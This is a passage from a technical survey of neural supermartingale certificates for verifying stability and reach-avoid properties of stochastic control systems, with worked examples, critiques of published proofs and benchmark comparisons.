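so V falls by x²(1 − x)² on average, which is V(x)². It never rises on average, and outside the set it falls by at least 0.0475², or about 0.0023. The system therefore settles with probability one. From x = ½, the expected number of visits outside the set is at most 0.25/0.00226, or about 111.

For the random walk from 0 to 10, the function V(x) = x breaks the rule at 0, where it rises by 0.4 on average. No other function could work, because the walk doesn't settle.

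### Why the grid check fails at the minimum

Ansaripour and colleagues knew of the persistence rule but rejected it because their verifier can't check it. A continuous V on a compact state space reaches its minimum at some state x*. V can't be lower at any state the system moves to from x*, so V can't fall on average at x*. But the grid check requires V to fall on average by more than τK at every point it covers.

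The check fails wherever the grid is placed. Some grid point x̃ lies within τ of x*, so V(x̃) exceeds the minimum by at most L_V·τ, and the expected fall at x̃ is at most L_V·τ. The check requires a fall of more than K·τ, and K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1) is at least L_V, so it fails at x̃. The sRSM avoids this by exempting the region where V is below M, but the exemption creates the gap in the proof.

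The minimum of V, at x*, also causes a problem that doesn't depend on the grid. Under the persistence rule, V may not rise on average from x*, and no next state can have a lower value, so V must also be at its minimum at almost every next state. The system therefore can't leave the set of states where V is lowest. If noise disturbs the system everywhere, a function with a single lowest point can't satisfy the rule.

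This invalidates one of the published certificates. Chakarov and colleagues study two adjoining rooms with a heater and use

V(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 18.3)² + (x₂ − 18.8)²,

where x₁ and x₂ are the temperatures in degrees Celsius. For random disturbances uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, they state that V rises on average nowhere, and conclude that the temperatures eventually stay within 17.8 to 18.7 and 18.4 to 19.3 degrees. But at (18.3, 18.8) V is zero, and after one step it averages at least 0.00006, because the noise alone contributes that much. The conclusion may still be true. Heat loss to the outside shrinks any deviation by at least 2.5% per step, and if the heater responds to temperature in the right direction, disturbances of 0.01 can sustain a deviation of at most about 0.4 degrees. Proving it would take a function that is flat in the middle.

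For Gaussian disturbances with a variance of 0.25, they claim only that the temperatures return infinitely often to a larger region, with the first between 16.9 and 19.6 degrees and the second between 17.3 and 20.2. The same V can be used to prove this, since the recurrence rule allows V to rise inside the target region.

### Every settled system has an inescapable core

A continuous persistence certificate on a compact space therefore contains a set that the system can't leave. Such a set can exist without a certificate. If the state space is compact, the dynamics and the policy are continuous, and the system eventually stays in a closed set C, then C has a nonempty subset that the system can't leave.

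We find it by first removing from C every state from which some possible disturbance leads out of C. We then remove from the remaining set, C₁, every state from which some possible disturbance leads out of C₁, and so on. For the walk and C = [0, 2.5], this leaves [0, 1.5], then [0, 0.5], and then nothing, because three upward steps lead out of C from every state.

If nothing remains after n rounds, as here, then from every state in C some sequence of at most n disturbances takes the system out of C. Because the dynamics are continuous, similar disturbances also take it out from nearby states. Each state in C therefore has a neighbourhood on which the chance of leaving within n steps is at least some positive number. By compactness, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover C, so the smallest of their bounds, q, is positive and holds for all of C. For the walk, q is 0.064. The chance of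 staying in C for kn steps is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows, so the system can't settle in C.

If some states remain after every round, the sets C, C₁, C₂, … are closed, nonempty and nested. In a compact space, such sets share at least one state, so their intersection K is nonempty. From any state in K, every possible next state is also in K, so K is an inescapable core.

The result also covers systems that only approach Xₛ. Such a system eventually stays within any fixed distance r > 0 of Xₛ, so there is a core for every r. These cores are nested, and their intersection is an inescapable core contained in Xₛ and its boundary.

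Abate and colleagues define the same set as the states from which the system stays in C for ever with probability one. Their argument that the system can't leave this set doesn't require compactness. Let h(x) be the probability of staying in C for ever from x. Inside C, h(x) is the average of h at the next state. Where h(x) = 1, that average is 1, and since h never exceeds 1, h must be 1 at almost every next state.

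Without compactness, however, the core can be empty. Abate and Ichtchenko describe a casino where a gambler bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin. The gambler may borrow without limit, but while in debt wins each bet with probability only (1 − ε)/2. From a debt of n dollars, the chance of ever getting out of debt is ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))ⁿ. This is positive for every n, so the gambler can get out of any debt. But it tends to zero as the debt grows, and with probability one the gambler eventually goes into debt and never gets out.

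The closedness assumption of the 2022 theorem is therefore less restrictive than it appears. On a compact space with continuous dynamics, a system can settle in a topologically closed set only if some part of that set is inescapable. One can keep Xₛ unchanged, look for a smaller set K inside it, prove with interval arithmetic that K is closed under the dynamics, and train an RSM for reaching K. The 2022 theorem then applies to K. This amounts to a persistence certificate V that equals the RSM outside K and zero on K. V decreases in expectation outside K and stays at zero once the system enters K. Because the closedness of K replaces the grid check on K, the minimum of V there causes no difficulty.

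This route is sound but doesn't work for every stable system, because the core may be so small that the system never reaches it. In the example with x² and 2x − x², repeatedly removing the escapable states shrinks [0, 0.05] to [0, 0.0253], then to [0, 0.0127], and in the limit to the point 0. The same happens near 1, so the core contains only 0 and 1. From any other start, the system approaches one of these points but never reaches it, so there is no RSM for reaching the core. No larger inescapable set exists inside the stabilisation set. The function x(1 − x) nevertheless proves that the system settles.

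## 2023 to 2026: unsafe states, tighter bounds and continuous time

The proofs so far assume that the system never leaves the state space, which is false under Gaussian noise, for example. Some systems also have unsafe states that they must never enter, such as a collision. In either case, the probability that the system reaches its target without first leaving the state space or entering an unsafe state may be below one. One can still try to prove that this probability is at least p, say 99%.

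### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Žikelić and colleagues presented a certificate for this property at the AAAI conference in 2023. A reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) is a continuous function V such that, for some fixed ε > 0,

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x,
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state,
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state, and
- E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside the target with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

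For p = 99%, V must be at least 100 on the unsafe states. To reach them, a trajectory must raise V a hundredfold, although V falls on average at each step.

The proof follows the trajectory until it enters the target or reaches a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p), then holds V constant. As with an RSM, the expected wait is at most V(x₀)/ε steps, so one of the two events happens with probability one. (The paper's appendix omits the division by ε.) By Kushner's inequality, the probability that V ever reaches 1/(1 − p) is at most V(x₀)·(1 − p), which is at most 1 − p. The trajectory therefore enters the target first with probability at least p.

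The stabilisation certificate in the previous section failed because its proof applied the same inequality to infinitely many climbs. The proof here covers the system only until it reaches the target, so it has to bound only one climb. If the target is also closed under the dynamics, the system stays there, so p is a lower bound on the probability that it settles.

The definition excludes p = 1, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite. Žikelić and colleagues allow p = 1 only if there are no unsafe states, and the RASM then becomes an ordinary RSM. If bounded disturbances can't carry the system from its starting states to an unsafe state, one can look for a closed region that contains the starting states but no unsafe ones, and train an RSM inside it.

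The random walk from the previous section, which steps up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6 between 0 and 10, makes a small example. Let the target be the states below 1, let the walk start anywhere up to 3, and let 10 be unsafe. The function V(x) = x/3 satisfies the conditions, but it is only 10/3 at the unsafe state, which gives p = 70%. An exponential function does better. With V(x) = 1.4^(x − 3), the expected next value is

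(0.4·1.4 + 0.6/1.4)·V(x) ≈ 0.9886·V(x),

so V falls by about 1.1% per step. At 10 it equals 1.4⁷ ≈ 10.5, which gives p = 90.5%. The true probability from 3 is 95.8%. Raising the base from 1.4 towards 1.5 brings the bound up to 94.1%, but the expected decrease shrinks to zero, so a grid check would need an ever finer mesh.

### The first experiments

Žikelić and colleagues verify a learned V's expected decrease using the grid check with the margin τK, and its conditions on starting and unsafe states using interval arithmetic. For comparison, they trained an ordinary RSM without regard to the unsafe states, rescaled it to be at most 1 on the starting states, and calculated p from its lowest value on the unsafe set. The table gives the highest probability verified with each method within three hours.

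| System | Rescaled RSM | RASM |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

An RSM has no reason to be large on the unsafe states, so it is not surprising that it gives weaker bounds.

A second experiment used 20 iterations of initial policy training instead of 100. Training only the certificate then failed on all three systems. Training the policy as well gave 96.7% for the two-variable system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but failed for the pendulum. The 96.7% is higher than the result with 100 iterations, so these percentages probably vary a good deal between training runs.

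### Treating the edge as unsafe

A RASM can replace the assumption that the system never leaves the state space. If a strip along the whole edge is unsafe and at least as wide as the longest possible step, a trajectory can't leave without first landing in the strip. The proof doesn't cover what happens after that, so it needs no assumptions about the dynamics outside the state space, but the guarantee falls from probability one to p.

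Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no strip around the state space is wide enough to contain every jump. The proof can instead treat everything outside the state space as a single unsafe state where V equals 1/(1 − p). An example is the one-dimensional loop x′ = 0.5x + 0.1ω on [−1, 1] with target [−0.4, 0.4], where ω is now standard normal rather than uniform. For p = 0.999999, V can be |x| inside the interval and 1,000,000 outside it. (This V isn't continuous, but the proof doesn't need continuity.) From x = 1, the loop jumps out of the interval with a probability of about 0.0000003, which adds about 0.3 to the expected next value of V. Jumps that stay inside add about 0.5, so V falls by about 0.2 in expectation. It falls by about 0.2 or more from every other state in the interval outside the target. Therefore, from every starting state in the interval, the loop reaches the target before leaving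 the interval with a probability of at least 99.9999%.

The same loop eventually leaves the target [−1, 1] with probability one, because its chance of jumping out never drops below some tiny positive number. So it can't settle there, and the 99.9999% applies only to the time before it first reaches the target.

Žikelić and colleagues do not use the certificate this way. They define the dynamics to map the state space into itself. In the two-variable benchmark, the unsafe strips are 0.1 wide and cover only a quarter of the edge, while one step can change x₁ by about 0.5. A suitable policy could keep this system inside, but the algorithm does not check that the trained policy does.

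### Taking the logarithm

High probabilities make a RASM steep. V has to rise from at most 1 on the starting states to at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe ones, so its Lipschitz constant is at least

(1/(1 − p) − 1) / (distance between the two sets).

For p = 99.9999% and a distance of 1, this is 999,999. The steepness is a problem near the target, where V and its decrease are both small but the grid check applies the same margin as next to the unsafe states.

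In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings and colleagues train the network to represent W = log V instead. The conditions become W ≤ 0 on the starting states, W ≥ log(1/(1 − p)) on the unsafe states, and

log E[exp(W(x′))] ≤ W(x) − ε

outside the target, wherever W is below the unsafe level. For p = 99.9999%, W has to rise to only 13.8.

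The next value of W differs by at most τK between a grid point and a nearby state, where K depends on the steepness of W. The next value of V = exp(W) therefore differs by a factor of at most e^(τK). This factor is constant and can move outside the expectation, so the check now needs a margin proportional to V rather than one based on the steepest part of V.

For the walk, V(x) = 1.4^(x − 3) has a slope of 3.5 at x = 10, so K is about 7.1. Near x = 1, V falls by only 0.0058 per step, so the mesh must be below 0.0008. The logarithm of V is a straight line with slope 0.34, so K is about 0.67, and the left side of the new condition is lower than W(x) by 0.0115 at every state away from the upper end. The mesh can therefore be up to 0.017, about 21 times coarser. In one of the paper's examples, with p = 99.99%, the mesh can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

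The new condition is harder to satisfy than one on E[W], because log E[exp(W)] is never lower than E[W]. In the walk, W falls by 0.067 per step on average, almost six times the decrease measured under the new condition. The paper calls the new condition "easier" to satisfy here, evidently a slip for "harder". Its experiments suggest that the lower steepness matters more than the added difficulty.

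### Tighter Lipschitz constants

The other source of excess is the network's own Lipschitz constant, which the earlier check computes as the product of the layer factors. Badings and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

a = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂), b = max(0, −x₁ + x₂),

and the output a + 2b. The first layer's factor is 4 + 1 = 5, because of x₁. The second layer's factor is 2, because of b. The product is 10. But x₁ acts mainly on a, which counts only half as much as b in the output.

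A weighted norm accounts for this by counting a change in a at half its size. The first factor falls to ½·4 + 1 = 3 and the second is still 2, so the product is 6. A short algorithm finds the best weights for the norm by working backwards from the output. Its result is the largest total for any input, where an input's total is found by multiplying the absolute network weights along each path to the output and adding the products. For x₁ the total is 4·1 + 1·2 = 6.

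This calculation still ignores signs. Raising x₁ raises a but lowers b, so the two effects partly cancel when both units are on. To account for this, Badings and colleagues write the ReLU function as ½z + ½|z|, the average of z and |z|. Since z passes through unchanged, its weights can be multiplied with their signs, which gives x₁ an effect of 4·1 − 1·2 = 2. Averaging this with the earlier 6 gives a bound of 4. This is the true constant, since the output is 4x₁ − x₂ when only a is on.

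The weighted-norm method took about 0.2 seconds on the trained networks. LipBaB, a program that can compute the exact constant if it runs long enough, took 0.5 seconds to find a first bound, which was on average 40% higher than the weighted-norm bound. It usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one. The verifier needs new constants in every round, so the faster method is more useful here.

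A further improvement uses separate Lipschitz constants for the state and the action. The original K uses one constant, L_f, for both. For the pendulum, L_f is 8.4 because of the torque, but a unit change in the state alone changes the next state by at most 1.8. With a policy whose Lipschitz constant is 1, separate constants reduce the bound on the change in the next state, per unit change in the current state, from 8.4·2 = 16.8 to 1.8 + 8.4 = 10.2.

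### Refining only where the check fails

When a grid point fails, either V is wrong there or the mesh is too coarse. Badings and colleagues distinguish the two by repeating the test without the margin. If the point still fails, no finer mesh can help, and the verifier returns the point to the learner. Otherwise it splits only the cell around that point, and cells that have passed don't need another check. The verifier sets the new mesh size from the decrease available at the point, so a narrow failure leads to a small refinement.

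For the one-dimensional loop with uniform noise, a uniform grid needed four cells on each side of the stabilisation set. Local refinement can start with two on each side, centred at 0.55 and 0.85, with a mesh of 0.15 and a margin of 0.375. The outer point passes with a decrease of 0.425. The inner point fails because its decrease is only 0.275. Splitting its cell in two produces the points 0.475 and 0.625 from the earlier table, which both pass. The proof then needs six cells in total instead of eight. The saving can be much larger in higher dimensions, where uniform refinement splits every cell into many smaller ones.

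### What the improvements achieved

Badings and colleagues compared their verifier with a baseline, their own implementation of the earlier RASM check, on the same machine. They ran each test ten times and counted it as a success if at least eight runs finished within 30 minutes. The table shows the highest probability verified and the average time.

| System | State variables | Baseline | Logarithm and tighter constants |
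|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80% (721 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% (252 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Triple integrator | 3 | fails at 90% | 99.9999% (454 s) |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% (400 s) |

The logarithm accounts for most of the gain in probability. The logarithm alone gave 99.9999% on the first linear system, the pendulum, collision avoidance and the triple integrator. The tighter constants alone gave only 90% on the pendulum and 99% on collision avoidance, but they often shortened the run time by a third or more. The planar robot needed both improvements. The baseline already used the separate constants for state and action and, it seems, local refinement, so the table doesn't show how much those two contributed.

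In a preliminary test with four state variables, five of ten runs reached 99.99% within 90 minutes. This is below the paper's standard for success, so the method reliably certified systems with at most three state variables.

For comparison, the simulation bound from the first section would need about 4.6 million successful runs to support a failure probability of one in a million, and it would still cover only a finite time. The certificate has no time limit, but it applies to the final policy, which may differ from the one the user supplied because the learner can change it during training.

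### Continuous time

Physical systems move continuously, and a model with discrete steps only approximates them. A proof for such a model also leaves open whether the system enters an unsafe state between two steps. Neustroev and colleagues therefore work with stochastic differential equations,

dX = f(X) dt + g(X) dB,

where the policy is already part of f and g. The drift f is the average velocity, the diffusion g is the strength of the noise, and B is Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Over a short time h, the state moves by f·h plus a Gaussian disturbance with standard deviation g·√h.

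In one dimension, expanding V to second order shows that its expected change over the time h is about h times

GV(x) = f(x)·dV/dx + ½·g(x)²·d²V/dx².

This expression is called the generator applied to V. Its first term is the change in V due to the drift, and its second is the change due to the noise, which moves the state up and down equally often. If V curves upwards, a step in one direction raises it more than an equal step in the other direction lowers it, so noise raises its average.

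The RASM conditions carry over to continuous time almost unchanged. V must be nonnegative, at most α on the starting states and at least β on the unsafe ones. The differential inequality GV(x) ≤ −ζ, for some ζ > 0, replaces the expected decrease per step and must hold outside the target wherever V is at most β. The system then reaches the target before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − α/β.

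One of their examples is dX = 0.4X dt + σX dB. Without noise the state grows exponentially, but with σ = 1 it converges to zero with probability one. The function V(x) = |x|ˢ shows why. Its generator is

GV(x) = s·(½s − 0.1)·|x|ˢ,

which is negative for s below 0.2 and positive for s = 2. As in the example of random sampling by Kushner and Tobias, a low power of |x| proves convergence where the square fails.

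Checking a neural certificate V is in one way simpler in continuous time than in discrete time. The generator G depends only on the derivatives of V at the current state, so the verifier doesn't have to average over disturbances. Neustroev and colleagues bound GV over whole cells by interval arithmetic, so they don't need a Lipschitz margin either. But V needs second derivatives, which rules out ReLU units. The interval bounds on GV are also loose, so the verifier splits each cell that fails in half along every dimension and checks the smaller cells.

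They certified two systems with two state variables each, a pendulum and geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise grows with the size of the variables. The required reach-avoid probability was 90%. Training needed about 3 verifications for the pendulum, at an average of 15 seconds each, and about 11 for the other system, at an average of 21 seconds each. The pendulum starts within 45° of hanging straight down, and its target includes every angle above the horizontal at moderate speed. They also claim a 90% probability of staying in the target, but that part of the proof has the gap described in the previous section.

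The reach-avoid bound also assumes that the system doesn't leave the region except through the unsafe set. The pendulum's unsafe set is two corner rectangles, so the theorem doesn't cover a pendulum that leaves elsewhere. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) includes the region's whole edge in the unsafe set. In continuous time, the edge doesn't need to be widened into a strip, because the path of a stochastic differential equation is continuous and can't jump over it.

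### Building the conditions into training

Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells and, for each cell, compute interval bounds on V and GV as functions of the network's weights. The loss adds up the amounts by which these bounds violate the conditions, and gradient descent can reduce it directly. Because the bounds cover every state in a cell, including those between sample points, V is a valid certificate once the loss reaches zero, and no separate verifier is needed.

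The paper also proves a partial converse. If a network satisfies all the conditions strictly, its loss becomes zero once the cells are small enough. This doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network. To limit the number of cells, the algorithm splits only the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions with some margin.

Kong and colleagues compared this with Neustroev and colleagues' method after removing that method's conditions for staying. The required reach-avoid probability was 95%.

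| System | State variables | Separate verifier | Conditions in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 129 s, 49,306 cells | 423 s, 9,227 cells |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 54 s, 92,911 cells | 14 s, 607 cells |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | out of memory | 640 s, 7,319 cells |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | not tried | 4,241 s, 61,228 cells |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | not tried | 114,282 s, 342,208 cells |

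The new method was slower on the pendulum, but it needed far fewer cells on both two-variable systems, and this made higher dimensions possible. The exponential growth remains, and the run with five variables took almost 32 hours, 27 times as long as the run with four.

The same loss can also train the policy. Kong and colleagues did this for systems with up to three state variables, again at 95%. The most realistic system is a model of the XV-15, an experimental NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, which must go from near-hover to forward flight. The computation for this model took about 23 hours.

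### Dimension and strength of the guarantee

Of the neural certificates so far, only the two earliest were meant to prove stability with probability one, and nobody tested them on systems with more than two state variables. All results in higher dimensions are bounds on a reach-avoid probability.

| Work | Highest dimension certified | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues | 2 | stability with probability one, if the system can't leave the two sets |
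| Ansaripour and colleagues | 2 | claimed stability with probability one; the valid part of the proof gives recurrence |
| Žikelić and colleagues | 2 | reach-avoid, up to 96.7% |
| Badings and colleagues | 3 | reach-avoid, up to 99.9999% |
| Neustroev and colleagues | 2 | reach-avoid, 90% |
| Kong and colleagues | 5 | reach-avoid, 95% |

The five-dimensional result is for an easy system. With the given controller, the function V(x) = |x|², the sum of the squared coordinates, satisfies GV = −2.96·|x|² in any number of dimensions. This short calculation proves that the state converges to the origin with probability one, but it doesn't give the 95% bound for avoiding the unsafe set. The benchmark therefore shows how the computation needed for the cells grows with dimension, but provides little evidence about harder systems of the same dimension.

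For higher dimensions, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random samples. They first train V in the usual way, then fix all layers except the last. Since V and GV are linear in the remaining weights, the conditions at the sample points form a linear program, which maximises the level β on the unsafe states. With a million samples and ten state variables, this took 94 seconds. Statistical theory then guarantees, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the conditions hold everywhere except on a set whose probability under the sampling distribution is at most 0.013%.

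This doesn't imply a reach-avoid probability, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge, because the bound is valid only if the conditions also hold on the exceptional set. That set can be wide even if its volume is tiny. In ten dimensions, a cube with sides 40% as long as those of the state space fills only about 0.01% of the space. Such a region could contain a trap from which the system never reaches the target.

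## 2024 to 2026: which stable systems have a certificate

A proof method is sound if every system with a certificate has the property, and complete if every system with the property has a certificate. The 2022 theorem shows that RSMs are sound. Completeness matters when the learner fails to find an RSM, because more training or a finer grid can help only if one exists. RSMs are not complete. The halving rule, for example, is stable but has no RSM, because the system approaches its stabilisation set without ever entering it. Some systems that do enter the set with probability one also have no RSM.

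### The fair random walk

The coin-tossing program from the section on Lyapunov functions is equivalent to a random walk on the whole numbers that moves up or down by 1 with equal probability and stops at 0. Let p be the probability of ever reaching 0 from 1. The first step leads to 0 half the time. Otherwise it leads to 2, and the walk must return to 1 and then reach 0, each with probability p. So p = ½ + ½p², whose only solution is p = 1.

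Let m be the average number of steps from 1 to 0. The same reasoning gives m = 1 + ½·2m = 1 + m, which no finite number satisfies. So m is infinite, and the walk therefore has no RSM.

A certificate exists exactly when the average time to reach the target is finite from every start. Kura and Unno (2025) prove this for general state spaces and a wider class of properties in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*. Their certificate is again the average number of steps remaining. This function can have jumps, so a continuous neural network cannot always represent it exactly. For example, under the rule x′ = 0.5x with target [−0.4, 0.4], the time is one step from 0.8 but two steps from any state just above it.

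The fair walk also explains why the casino with unlimited loans, described earlier, is hard to certify. The example comes from *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), by Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy. The gambler ends up permanently in debt with probability one. But while the gambler is solvent, their money follows a fair walk, so the average time until the first debt is infinite. The persistence rule from two sections back bounds the average number of steps outside the target, so it can't prove that the gambler ends up permanently in debt. According to the same paper, no earlier certificate for such properties could either, if it assigns a single real number to each state.

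### What a bounded state space changes

Suppose there is a wall at N, so that a step up from N leaves the walker at N. The average time to reach 0 from x is then x(2N + 1 − x), or 2N steps when x = 1. This time is finite for every N but grows without limit as N increases. As a function of x, it is also an RSM with ε = 1.

A similar result holds whenever the state space is compact and the dynamics and policy are continuous. If such a system reaches the interior of Xₛ with probability one from every starting state, a continuous RSM exists. The interior is the set of states with a small ball around them that lies inside Xₛ. For Xₛ = [−0.4, 0.4], it is everything except the two endpoints.

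To construct the RSM, choose a continuous function φ that equals 1 outside the interior and lies between 0 and 1 inside it, always below 1. For the interval, φ(x) = min(1, |x|/0.4) will do. Then define

aₙ(x) = Eₓ[φ(x₀)·φ(x₁)·…·φ(xₙ)] and V(x) = a₀(x) + a₁(x) + a₂(x) + …

V is the average final value of a counter that, at each state x on the trajectory, adds one with probability φ(x) and otherwise stops for good. The counter can stop only in the interior of Xₛ, and it gets past the first n + 1 states with probability aₙ.

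The proof has four steps.

1. Each aₙ is continuous. For any fixed disturbances, a small change in the starting state changes the first n states only slightly. The products lie between 0 and 1, so their average also changes only slightly.
2. For some N, a_N is below 1 everywhere. From each x, there is some n by which the system has a positive chance of having entered the interior, so aₙ(x) < 1. By continuity, the same n works for all nearby starts. By compactness, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover X, and N can be the largest of their values of n, since aₙ never increases with n. Let q < 1 be the highest value of a_N.
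3. The sum converges uniformly. Wherever the system is, the counter gets past the next N + 1 states with probability at most q. The first N + 1 terms of the sum are therefore at most 1 each, the next N + 1 at most q, the next at most q², and so on. The total is at most (N + 1)/(1 − q). These limits don't depend on x, so V is continuous.
4. Taking the first factor out of each product gives V(x) = φ(x)·(1 + E[V(x′)]). Outside the interior φ is 1, so E[V(x′)] = V(x) − 1.

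V is therefore nonnegative and continuous, and it falls by exactly 1 on average outside Xₛ. For the rule x′ = 0.5x, V is about 2.64 at x = 0.8 and has no jump there.

The second step requires compactness. On the unbounded walk, a walk starting at 1,000 cannot reach 0 within 999 steps, and walks can start arbitrarily far away, so no single N works for every start. The second step needs only a positive chance of entering the interior from each start, because on a compact space with continuous dynamics this implies that the system enters with probability one.

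By the universal approximation theorem, a neural network with enough units can stay within any chosen distance of a continuous function on a compact set. Let W be a network that is everywhere within 1/3 of V. Outside Xₛ,

E[W(x′)] ≤ E[V(x′)] + 1/3 = V(x) − 2/3 ≤ W(x) − 1/3.

W can't be lower than −1/3, so W + 1/3 is a neural RSM with ε = 1/3.

Reaching the interior is also necessary. If a continuous V falls by ε at every state outside Xₛ, then by continuity it does so on the boundary too, and the usual proof shows that the system reaches the interior. Reaching the boundary isn't enough. For example, let Xₛ be [−0.4, 0.4], where states above 0.4 follow x′ = max(0.4, x/2), states below −0.4 follow the mirrored rule, and all other states stay fixed. From anywhere in [−1, 1], this system reaches Xₛ in at most two steps. But a state just above 0.4 moves to 0.4, and a continuous V can't fall by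 a fixed ε over an arbitrarily short distance.

Enlarging the target slightly removes this obstacle, as it did for the halving rule. If a system is almost-surely asymptotically stable, then from every starting state it comes within any distance r > 0 of Xₛ with probability one. Under compactness and continuity assumptions, a neural RSM therefore exists for reaching the enlarged set. Proving that the system stays there is a separate problem.

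### Published converse theorems

Converse theorems, which derive a certificate from stability, have a long history. The standard textbook on general state spaces is *Markov Chains and Stochastic Stability* by Sean Meyn and Richard Tweedie. Its criteria for recurrence also use average hitting times, which need not be continuous.

*Stability Analysis for Stochastic Hybrid Inclusions* (Zhang and Su, 2022) seems to contain the closest published match to the construction above. Zhang and Su survey systems in which the state and the disturbance may allow several next states. If the trajectories of such a system keep returning to an open bounded set, a continuous or even smooth function exists that certifies that they do. The theorems require the dynamics to be locally bounded and to satisfy a weak form of continuity. Zhang and Su note that without such conditions, a continuous Lyapunov function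 may not exist even for systems without noise.

Osinenko and Yaremenko (2025), in *Some remarks on stochastic converse Lyapunov theorems*, describe the earlier constructions for recurrence as rather complex and offer simpler ones for a policy that stabilises the system with probability at least 1 − η, provided that an explicit bound on the speed of convergence is available. They also remark that the distance to the target tends to zero with probability one if the average distance does, which is false in general. The first section's example of a system knocked out of its set at step t with probability 1/t is a counterexample if the state includes the step number.

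### Existence is not a search method

The compactness argument doesn't bound how large the network has to be. If the wall in the random walk is at N = 1,000, the average time to reach 0 can be as high as about a million steps. V is at least as large, and the network has to match it to within 1/3. Gradient descent is also not guaranteed to find suitable weights.

The grid can also need many points. Suppose the walk runs on the real interval [0, N] and has to reach [0, 0.5]. From 1 it needs 2N steps on average, so any RSM must be higher at 1 than at 0 by at least 2N times its smallest expected decrease. Because the RSM is so steep relative to that decrease, the 2022 check can pass on a grid that includes the whole numbers only if the mesh is below 1/(4N). This takes about 2N² grid points, or two million for N = 1,000, even though the system has one state variable.

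In principle, a program could search for an RSM exhaustively by trying all networks with rational weights on ever finer grids, with ever tighter bounds on the expectations. If the dynamics and policy are Lipschitz and the system reaches the interior, the program would eventually find an RSM and verify it. But nobody could say in advance how long this would take, and the program would never stop if the system had no RSM.

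### Streett supermartingales

An engineer may want to prove properties other than reaching a set and staying in it. For example, a delivery robot might have to visit its charging station infinitely often and use a lift only finitely often. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificate for all ω-regular properties, which are the properties of infinite trajectories that a finite automaton can recognise.

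The basic unit is the Streett pair (A, B), introduced with the persistence rule. A trajectory satisfies the pair if it visits A finitely often or B infinitely often. For example, the requirement to visit a target infinitely often is the pair where A is the whole space and B is the target. For a more complicated property, one adds the current state of the property's automaton to the system's state and finds one certificate for each of the automaton's pairs.

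A Streett supermartingale is a nonnegative function V that, on average, falls by at least ε on states in A but not B and does not rise on states in neither set. The 2024 definition also limits its average rise in B to a constant M.

The proof uses a theorem that Robbins and Siegmund published in 1971. Suppose a nonnegative process falls on average by at least Uₜ − Wₜ at step t, where Uₜ and Wₜ are nonnegative and known by step t. Then, with probability one, if the sum of all Wₜ is finite, so is the sum of all Uₜ. Here Uₜ is ε on visits to A outside B, and Wₜ is M on visits to B. So if the system visits B only finitely often, it also visits A only finitely often.

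One of their examples starts at 0 and, with equal probability, runs through either the positive whole numbers or the negative odd numbers. The property to prove is that the state is even infinitely often or eventually stays negative. Each half of the property holds with probability only ½, so a certificate for recurrence or persistence alone can't prove it. A Streett supermartingale equal to 1 at odd numbers and 0 at even numbers proves the whole property. It falls at every positive odd number, may rise at even numbers, and stays at 1 along the negative odd numbers.

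The constant M turns out to be an unnecessary restriction. Kura and Unno give a program without any randomness:

```
while true:
    m := n
    while m > 0:
        m := m − 1
    n := n + 1
```

The program returns to the outer loop infinitely often. Between consecutive visits, it goes through the inner loop n times, and n keeps growing. After a single rise of at most M, V would have to fall by ε n times, which is impossible once n is large enough. Kura and Unno therefore drop the condition on B. The resulting certificate exists exactly when the average number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite from every starting state. For this program, V can be zero in the outer loop and m + 1 in the inner one.

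### The form of the function

Whether a search succeeds also depends on the kind of function it covers. The 2024 algorithm searches for a V of a given form, such as a polynomial of a chosen degree, and is complete only in the sense that it finds a certificate of that form if one exists. Requiring V to be nonnegative can exclude simple candidates. For instance, a loop that subtracts ever larger numbers from x until x is negative has the natural ranking function V = x, but this V becomes negative at the end, and the nonnegative version, max(x + 1, 0), isn't a polynomial.

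Letting a certificate function V take negative values after the loop ends is risky when the program is random. Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026) recall an example in *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*. The program starts with x at 0. On round k, it sets x to −2ᵏ⁺¹ and stops with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, and otherwise it leaves x at 0 and continues. The function V = x falls by 1 on average in each round because the jumps grow as they become less likely, but the probability of ever stopping is at most ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½.

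Takisaka and colleagues prove that this can't happen for polynomial certificates and a broad class of random inputs, including all bounded ones, under the program model that such algorithms use. On 170 synthetic programs, relaxing the requirement raised the success rate by 20 to 23.5 percentage points. The gain matters less for neural certificates, because a single ReLU unit can compute max(x + 1, 0) and a continuous function on a compact space already has a lower bound.

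### Certificates for infinite average times

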